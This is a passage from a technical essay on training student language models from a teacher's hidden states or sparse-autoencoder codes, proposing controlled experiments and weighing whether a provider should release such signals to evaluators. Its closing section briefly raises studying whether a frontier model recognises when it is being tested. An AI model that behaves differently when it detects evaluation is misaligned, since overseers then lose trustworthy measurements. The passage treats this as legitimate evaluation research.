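Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OPMD* (On-Policy Mechanism Distillation), start from the same difficulty. They inserted a teacher's hidden state into a running student through a projection. When the projection was trained to make the two models' states as similar as possible, the insertion could severely disrupt the student's text. When it was trained to improve the student's output, the insertion raised accuracy at many depths.

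Their method therefore builds a new target before it trains the student. At chosen layers, a projection $P$ turns the teacher's state $h_T$ into an addition to the student's own state $h_S$,

$$\tilde h_S = h_S + P(h_T).$$

Both models stay frozen while the projections learn to make the student's final probabilities match the teacher's. The resulting states $\tilde h_S$ contain information from the teacher in a form the student's later layers can use. In the second stage, the student learns to produce these states by itself, on text it has written. The only loss is squared error on hidden states. The teacher and the projections are then no longer needed.

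The table gives accuracy on the 40 AMC 2023 problems after 512 updates of the student. The output baseline uses the teacher's full probabilities. RL-Math is a version of Qwen3-4B trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning.

| Teacher and student | Original student | Outputs only | OPRD-Bridge | OPMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.5 | 35.3 | 33.3 | 39.1 |
| RL-Math, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.5 | 33.1 | 29.7 | 40.2 |
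| RL-Math, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 37.2 | 38.8 | 38.9 | 41.4 |

OPMD scored higher than output training in four of six AIME comparisons, tied in one and scored slightly lower in one. The extra 96 to 128 updates needed to build the projections don't explain OPMD's lead. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, OPMD reached 39.0% after 768 student updates, while output training reached 36.5% after 1,024.

Shi and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative, adding an ordinary hidden-state loss to the output loss. When they trained the projections and the student together, training collapsed at all three loss weights. At the smallest weight, 0.01, the student solved 3.4% of the AMC problems and every answer ran to the length limit. Fitting the projections beforehand seemed to solve the problem at first. After 512 updates the student reached 38.0%, more than the 35.3% from outputs alone, but by 1,024 updates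 it had fallen to 7.2%. OPMD rose to 40.7% over the same period.

So a loss on hidden states alone can train a student from another starting point, as long as the student's later layers can use the target. In support of this, the original student improved from 14.8% to 31.9% when its first seven layers were replaced with the trained student's and the other 21 were left unchanged.

Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles the situation of an outsider who has a teacher's text and internal signals but no logits. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers written by Qwen3-4B, with and without the hidden-state targets. Adding the targets raised accuracy on AMC from 22.5% to 25.3% and on AIME 2025 from 1.5% to 1.8%, but lowered it on AIME 2024 from 4.3% to 3.9%. The AMC gain is promising, but the comparison with the text-trained baseline is the only evidence of what the targets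 added, and the AIME scores are too low to support much of a conclusion.

### Random directions as a baseline

If features do help a student, their meaning may not be the reason. Etcibasi and Cinbis (2026), in *You Don't Need Aligned Representations*, trained image classifiers to match the similarities between their teachers' hidden vectors and 500 random directions. A fixed random matrix first maps the teacher's vector to 256 dimensions, and a small learned network maps the student's vector to the same space. The student learns to match these similarities for the whole image and for each position in it, while also training on the class labels.

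On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 student with a transformer teacher reached 74.0% without distillation, 78.7% with logits, 78.9% with FitNets and 85.2% with random directions. The advantage of random directions was much smaller on ImageNet. There, a ResNet-18 student with a different transformer teacher reached 70.2% with logits, 70.4% with FitNets and 71.4% with random directions, while another recent method reached 71.7%.

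Random directions can work because, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random linear map approximately preserves the inner products between vectors, so inputs that the teacher treats as similar get similar targets. The method also changes the loss to compare distributions and patterns of similarity instead of raw coordinates.

Etcibasi and Cinbis then trained the directions along with the student. Accuracy fell on all four pairs of models they tried, by 0.5 to 3.6 points compared with random directions. They attribute this to the target changing during training. An SAE's dictionary wouldn't have that problem, because it is learned from the teacher beforehand and stays fixed, so the experiment doesn't show that random directions beat an SAE. It does show that a target can be very useful without meaningful features.

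A learned dictionary should therefore outperform random directions before any gain is attributed to its features. One control would be a random dictionary with the same number of entries, the same number active at each token and the same loss. A stricter control would use the same number of bytes. For example, the earlier 155-byte record of 64 features could be replaced with 155 random projections of the raw activation, stored at one byte each, which takes no SAE training.

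### What should carry over to sparse codes

All these experiments used dense hidden states or similarities to every direction. Feature-only training should also collapse with sparse codes, because the loss doesn't measure whether the student's later layers can use its hidden state. If a student predicts the teacher's features through a learned head, the head can adapt to almost any invertible change in that state. The code loss then stays low even though the later layers can no longer use the state. Passing the state through a projection and the teacher's frozen encoder has the same weakness.

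When feature targets are combined with the teacher's outputs, the student should still need a way to use the features it predicts. In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, predicting SAE features helped only modestly unless the student also fed its predictions back into its hidden states.

OPMD's method could also work with codes. The trainer would replace $P(h_T)$ with $\sum_i f_i\,p_i$, where $f_i$ is the published strength of feature $i$ and $p_i$ is a learned vector in the student's space. With the dictionary and student sizes used earlier, these vectors contain 134 million numbers to learn. Shi and colleagues built their projections from at most about 7 million tokens, which is too few to learn vectors for rare features. A trainer who has the teacher's decoder could set $p_i = P d_i$, where $d_i$ is the decoder's vector for feature $i$, and learn only the projection $P$, which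 has 8.4 million numbers. Nobody seems to have tried either version.

It is less clear whether training with an output loss would be as unstable with sparse codes as with dense states. Sparse codes leave most of the student's state free, which may reduce the conflict between the two losses. If the explanation in *LastOPD* is right, they also have a practical advantage. Each feature is a separate target, so the trainer could drop the ones the student never learns to predict, whereas the unusable part of a dense state is not labelled. But the dropped features might be the specialised ones that made the teacher worth copying.

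The success with JustRL is the least likely result to carry over to an outsider, because it depended on a student with nearly the same hidden states as the teacher, and only the owner of a closed model has such a student. Both OPRD and OPMD also ran the teacher on text the student had just written. A stored file of codes wouldn't cover this new text, so the provider would have to return codes for any text a customer submits. The JustRL experiment used 8,000 student answers, roughly 50 million tokens.

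Codes from the teacher's final layer can avoid the collapse. If the recipient also knows how much each feature raises or lowers every token's score, they can add up these effects to get approximate logits, much as *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* recovers exact logits from full states. The student would then train on an output target, but it would learn nothing beyond what the logits contain, and the reconstruction error would make those logits less accurate.

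### Added loss, first stage or sole target

Adding a feature loss to text or output training is the safest of the three arrangements, and most of the successful experiments in earlier sections used it, including SAE-FD and the speech students. It can still do harm if the feature loss is too strong. Write $g_{\text{out}}$ and $g_{\text{feat}}$ for the gradients of the two losses and $\lambda$ for the weight of the feature loss. For a small step of ordinary gradient descent, the output loss falls only if

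$$1 + \lambda\,\frac{\|g_{\text{feat}}\|}{\|g_{\text{out}}\|}\cos(g_{\text{feat}}, g_{\text{out}}) > 0.$$

If the feature gradient is ten times as long as the output gradient and their cosine is −0.05, a weight of 1 on the feature loss halves the progress on the output loss, and a weight of 3 reverses it. *CAFE* (2026), a study of speech recognition, compared feature losses by measuring the ratio of gradient lengths and the cosine on training batches. It also tested each of its three feature losses without logit distillation. The loss with a learned projection stopped falling, although CKA between student and teacher rose from 0.49 to between 0.83 and 0.87 under all three. A flat feature loss therefore doesn't prove that the student has stopped changing, but it is a reason to check the setup.

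Anyone who adds feature targets should also train a student without them and compare the two more than once during training. When Shi and colleagues added a hidden-state loss to output training, the student looked better than one trained on outputs alone at 512 updates, but the added loss had ruined it by 1,024. If the advantage from features shrinks, reducing the feature loss's weight to zero partway through training would keep the early gain, though none of these studies tested such a schedule.

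Training on features first makes sense when it gives the student a better starting point for output training. This worked for FitNets and for Tran and colleagues' sparse labels, both with image classifiers. It failed for Davey and Broman's DeepSeek-style student, which needed another 60,000 steps just to recover, and OPRD-Bridge followed by output training did worse than output training alone. The first stage should be short, since the useful part of the gain in *LastOPD* came within about ten steps. A fair test compares the two-stage student with one trained only on outputs for the same total number of steps. If the student predicts text worse after the first stage than before, the trainer should check that it recovers quickly in the second.

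Training on features alone is reasonable only if the student's later layers can already use the target, either because teacher and student share an origin or because the trainer has built the target inside the student, as OPMD does. The feature loss can't reveal a failure, because in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* it kept falling while the students became useless. Perplexity on ordinary text and the share of answers that run to the length limit would show the problem. The trainer should measure both every few steps at the start, because the collapse in *LastOPD* took only about ten steps.

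## Testing the question on an open-weight teacher and judging a release

Researchers could answer much of the question with an open model by computing its raw activations and sparse codes for the same tokens and training otherwise identical students on each. The nearest existing attempt seems to be *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a set of SAEs for all 64 layers of an open model. Its author built them to select features for training a draft model, a small model that proposes tokens for the large one to check. That project aims to speed up generation, but measuring how much an outsider could learn from codes requires a controlled comparison.

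### Choosing a teacher

The teacher needs open weights, published SAEs with known reconstruction errors, and licences that allow training another model on its activations. Delisle and Tan measured several public SAE collections on the same Wikipedia text. The table shows the share of variance left unexplained by one middle-layer SAE from each collection. The last column excludes the loud direction. The Qwen3 figures also exclude the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths.

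| Teacher | Collection | Layer | Features | Active per token | Unexplained | Outside the loud direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope 2 | 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 11.3% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 21 | 131,072 | 58 | 17.5% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 16 | 131,072 | 35 | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen-Scope | 18 | 65,536 | 50 | 32.9% | 33.7% |

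Gemma Scope 2 suits the experiment best because it has SAEs that differ in only one property at a time. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at four depths in each model, with four dictionary sizes and targets of 10, 50 and 150 active features, and they released SAEs trained with extra random seeds for one combination. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models, but five of them have only one dictionary size. For the other two, the larger dictionary also has more active features, so an experimenter couldn't separate the two effects.

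Gemma 3 4B would be a reasonable first teacher. The researchers could read its activations at layer 17, halfway through the model, using a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, about 50 of them active per token. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* recommends that dictionary size or the next larger one for most purposes. Before training, the researchers would have to check Gemma 3's terms. Qwen forbids using its SAEs to interfere with model capabilities except for scientific research, an exception that should cover an academic test but might not cover a commercial copy.

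The researchers should measure the SAE's error again on their own text before training any student. When Delisle and Tan lengthened Pythia-160M's input passages from 128 tokens to 2,049, the variance its SAE left unexplained rose from 2.4% to 11.9%, although the error outside the loud direction hardly changed. The error can also depend on the version of the model. According to Qwen's model card, using a base model's SAE on a post-trained version is reasonable in most situations. But *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the SAE for Qwen3-1.7B-Base explained only half the variance in the instruction-tuned model on 549 prompts it had refused or answered wrongly. An earlier check had given 82% because it used the wrong layer.

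A low reconstruction error isn't enough to show that the codes are worth learning. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), SAEs explained about as much variance in the activations of an untrained copy of Pythia-70M as in those of the trained model.

### Nine students

Each of the nine students uses the Gemma 3 1B architecture, starts from random weights and trains on 2 billion tokens. Starting from random weights makes it unlikely that a student already has the ability it seems to learn. The first student trains on ordinary web documents. The other eight train on the teacher's continuations of the openings of those documents, and seven of them also have a second training target.

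| Student | Target besides the next token | Bytes added per token |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | None | 0 |
| Teacher text | None | 0 |
| Cached logits | 50 random draws from the teacher's probabilities | 38 |
| Raw activations | The full vector | 5,120 |
| Compressed activations | The vector as 123 codebook entries | 123 |
| Sparse codes | Active features and strengths | 123 |
| Decoded reconstructions | The vector decoded from the sparse code | 123 |
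| Random-dictionary codes | Codes from an SAE with random features | 123 |
| Shuffled codes | Sparse codes moved to other tokens | 123 |

The three students with vector targets use the same squared error and the same type of learned projection. The three with code targets share a classification loss for which features are active and a regression loss for how strongly. Earlier comparisons of features with raw activations usually changed both the loss and the signal. Training on decoded reconstructions separates the two effects, because it changes the signal but keeps the squared error used for raw activations.

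| Comparison | Hypothesis it tests |
|---|---|
| Teacher text against text only | The teacher's writing is already a better training text |
| Raw activations against teacher text | Hidden states add something that codes could recover |
| Sparse codes against teacher text | Codes add something to the text |
| Sparse codes against cached logits | Codes are worth more than the teacher's ordinary outputs |
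| Decoded reconstructions against raw activations | The student needs what the SAE discards |
| Sparse codes against decoded reconstructions | A list of features is easier to learn from than a vector |
| Sparse codes against compressed activations | An SAE beats ordinary compression at the same size |
| Sparse codes against random-dictionary codes | The student benefits from learned features |
| Sparse codes against shuffled codes | The code has to belong to its token |

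A provider that already shows logits would also want a version of the test in which every student gets them, to see whether the feature activations add anything beyond the logits.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at, or kept close to, their random starting values. These partly random SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, so a tie between the two students would not be surprising. For the random dictionary, an SAE with a frozen encoder is the right control, because the student is trained only on which features are active and how strongly. In that version, what each feature responds to is random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.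 If the decoder were frozen instead, the encoder could still learn useful firing patterns.

For the shuffled codes, each token gets the code of a randomly chosen token from another document. A stricter version uses the code from another occurrence of the same word. If a student gained as much from these same-word codes as from the original codes, it would be learning about words in general and nothing about how the teacher represents the particular passage.

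The researchers should run the comparison twice. In the first round, each student with a second target gets that target for all 2 billion tokens, which represents the case where a provider limits the number of queries. In the second, each gets the same 246 gigabytes of storage, the amount the codes need. That holds raw activations for only 48 million tokens, so the raw-activation student trains on text alone for the rest. The cached logits can cover about 40 different tokens per position instead of 12. The two text students stay the same, because 246 gigabytes of text would be more than 100 billion tokens.

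Training one student would take roughly 27 hours on an A100, a common data-centre GPU, at 40% of its peak speed. Five random seeds for each of the nine students would take about 1,200 GPU-hours, excluding tuning and the teacher's own runs. Davey and Broman used about 2,000 GPU-hours for all their experiments. Their open-source software handles logits, hidden states and models of different widths, but the code losses would have to be added.

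### The recovered share

Four measures cover different kinds of learning. Loss on unseen human text measures general ability, and KL divergence from the teacher on the same text measures how closely the student imitates the teacher. The third measure is task scores, such as results on multiple-choice exams, and the fourth is accuracy on rare knowledge. The rare-knowledge questions cover people, places and technical terms, grouped by how often each appears in the training text. Only questions that the teacher answers correctly should count. Broad topic probes can't replace the fourth measure, because even Sarkar and Deka's narrowest student passed them.

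For each measure, the recovered share compares what the codes add with what raw activations add:

$$R = \frac{\text{codes} - \text{baseline}}{\text{raw} - \text{baseline}}.$$

The baseline is the student trained on teacher text. The formula works for losses too, since both differences are then negative. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Measure | Baseline | Raw activations | Sparse codes | $R$ |
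|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen text (nats) | 2.900 | 2.840 | 2.852 | 80% |
| Rare-knowledge accuracy | 22.0% | 28.0% | 23.5% | 25% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 41.0% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 225% |

With results like these, the codes would carry most of what helps with ordinary text and little of the teacher's rare knowledge. If each average has a standard error of 0.5 points, the 225% is meaningless, because the raw activations' gain of 0.4 points has a 95% range from about −1.0 to 1.8 and there may have been no gain to recover. The rare-knowledge result is usable but imprecise, with a range for $R$ of roughly 4% to 46%. Resampling the seeds and the questions together would give such a range directly.

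$R$ is also misleading when raw activations lower the student's score, as they often did in the experiments described earlier. If the baseline scored 30%, raw activations 27% and codes 28.5%, $R$ would be 50% even though both signals lowered the score. If codes had instead reached 33%, $R$ would be −100% even though they were the most useful signal. The three scores should therefore always appear next to the ratio.

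*SharedSAE* uses a simpler ratio, the share of ceiling, which divides the variance that a shared dictionary explains by the variance that a dedicated SAE explains. This is reasonable for explained variance, because zero means no better than predicting the average. For student accuracy, the ratio would overstate the codes' contribution. With the invented rare-knowledge scores, it would be 23.5/28.0, or 84%, but most of that would come from what the student had learned from text.

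### Separating error from missing features

A low recovered share could come from inaccurate codes or from features missing from the dictionary. Changing the number of active features mainly tests accuracy. In Delisle and Tan's measurements on layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B, increasing the number of active features from 22 to 61 in a dictionary of about 16,000 features lowered the unexplained variance from 16.6% to 12.4%. Making the dictionary four times as large, with about 61 features active, lowered it only a little further, to 11.3%. But a larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts, so it could improve the rare-knowledge score even if it hardly changes the unexplained variance.

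Separately trained SAEs also differ in their features, which makes the comparison less clear. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) describes a single SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 features, up to 128 of them active. At every sparsity tested, it reconstructed activations at least as well as SAEs trained only for that sparsity. With such an SAE, the researchers could change the number of active features and keep the same labels.

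Reconstruction quality can't show which concepts an SAE has missed. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, found 43%.

To test the effect of missing features more directly, the researchers could pick a few hundred rare concepts that have features in the dictionary, delete the features for a random half of the concepts from the codes, and train another student. If the student did worse only on questions about the deleted half, the codes must have carried that knowledge. If it did equally well on both halves, it didn't learn those facts from the features, and a more complete dictionary might not help.

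The layer also matters because codes from near the output contain much of the information in the logits, so their advantage over cached logits should shrink there. Gemma Scope 2 covers four depths, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model, which is enough to see such a trend.

### How the results could mislead

The student may match the codes without predicting like the teacher. If so, the KL divergence between their predictions will stay level or rise while the code loss falls. The researchers should also freeze the student trained on teacher text and train a new head on it to predict the codes. If that head predicts them nearly as well as the feature-trained student does, feature training has changed little inside the student.

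A gain may come from having an extra loss, whatever its content, because any second target changes the size of the gradients and the relative weight of ordinary text. The distilled model in *The Generative Gap Between Speculative Drafter and Continuous Diffusion Language Model* (2026) adds a loss on the teacher's probabilities and also cuts the weight of the text loss to a tenth. The paper acknowledges that its result can't separate the effects of these two changes. In the experiment proposed here, an improvement from shuffled codes would suggest that the extra loss helps regardless of its content. Every student should get the same number of attempts at tuning its loss weight, or the one with the most attempts will look best.

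An outsider would probably start with a pretrained model, which may already have the ability, so the researchers should repeat the main comparisons with a pretrained student. Codes from a weak teacher are a useful control in these comparisons. If the student improves as much with codes from Gemma 3 270M as with codes from the 4B model, the training has probably brought out something the student could already do. That is also the most likely explanation for much of the Resa results.

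The result can also depend on one lucky seed. The loss may vary little between seeds, as in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, where it varied by only 0.24% for the narrowest student, but accuracy on a few hundred questions is much less stable. Students that share a seed should start from the same weights and train on the same text in the same order, so that researchers can compare them pair by pair. If codes beat the baseline with three seeds and lose with two, the result is inconclusive. Researchers should also check whether the result depends on the SAE's seed, which they can do with the extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2.

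### A provider's decision

Suppose a university group wants to study whether a closed frontier model recognises when someone is testing it. The group asks the provider for internal signals on 5,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. The provider already sells the model's text, so the relevant risk is the additional risk from releasing the signals.

The recovered share alone can't settle this, because 90% of a tiny gain is harmless, while 20% of a large one may not be. A better measure for the provider is how much extra teacher text would improve a student by the same amount. If codes for 10 million tokens helped as much as another 12 million tokens of text, anyone could buy the same improvement through the ordinary interface. If they helped as much as another 2 billion, the provider would be giving away something valuable. The test should use the quantity and kind of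 text that the group asked for. A small quota isn't automatically safe, since the sparse labels in the image experiments helped most when the student had only a few examples.

| Signal | What the group loses without it | What the test should show before release |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions for each conversation | Any sign of recognition that the model doesn't write down | No gain over teacher text from a list of features without positions |
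| Support at each token | The sentence that triggers the recognition | A gain worth little extra text, at the group's quota |
| Strengths | Comparisons between stronger and weaker cases | Little further gain over the support |
| Codes for several layers | Where in the model the recognition arises | The same, with all the layers as targets together |
| Decoder | A way to see which features are near-duplicates | Little further gain from decoded targets, even with far more text than the quota |
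| Raw activations | Probes for anything the dictionary lacks | A small gain from raw activations themselves |

The decoder needs the strictest test because the provider can't withdraw it once released, and it reveals the model's width regardless of how the students turn out. Raw activations matter most for this group if the dictionary has no feature that represents being tested. Without them, the group couldn't tell whether the model fails to recognise the test or the SAE fails to capture that recognition.

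Published proposals support giving some outsiders access to more than text. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that access to internal states helps evaluators find dangerous abilities they would miss by sampling answers, and gives governments and the public more reason to trust the results. They call limited access to activations grey-box, and full access to activations and gradients white-box. Their scheme has no separate category for SAE codes, but these would fit the grey-box level. Codes could be especially useful when time is short. Outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to train new probes but enough to search existing features.

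The same proposal warns that activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer a model, that evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge between them, and that safeguards take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting accounts, recording what evaluators do and requiring confidentiality agreements. Their argument is about chosen evaluators under contract, so it doesn't support a public interface that returns codes to every customer.

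A reasonable compromise would let the university group use some signals without taking copies of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes clean rooms, isolated environments for analysing sensitive information. The group could run its probes on raw activations in such a room and take only the scores and graphs out. If the test showed a small gain, the group could take home the supports and strengths for its 10 million tokens. Under these arrangements, it would lose little by not having its own copy of the decoder. Other researchers would lose more, because they would need their own access to check the raw-activation results.

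A test on Gemma 3 4B would leave the provider very uncertain about how the result applies to a frontier model. A frontier model has abilities that no small open model has, and it may work out things that it doesn't write down, which would make its codes more valuable compared with its text. But its features may be too rare or too hard to compute for a small student to learn, and its dictionary may miss more of them. Repeating the experiment with the same student and teachers from 1 to 27 billion parameters would show whether the gain from codes grows with the teacher's size. A rising trend would be a good reason to delay the release, but a flat one wouldn't prove that a frontier model's codes are safe to release.

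The provider has the frontier model, the SAE and the raw activations, so it can train the same students in-house before it releases anything, rather than rely on that extrapolation. Publishing the results would also let outsiders judge whether the provider has a good reason to withhold its codes.
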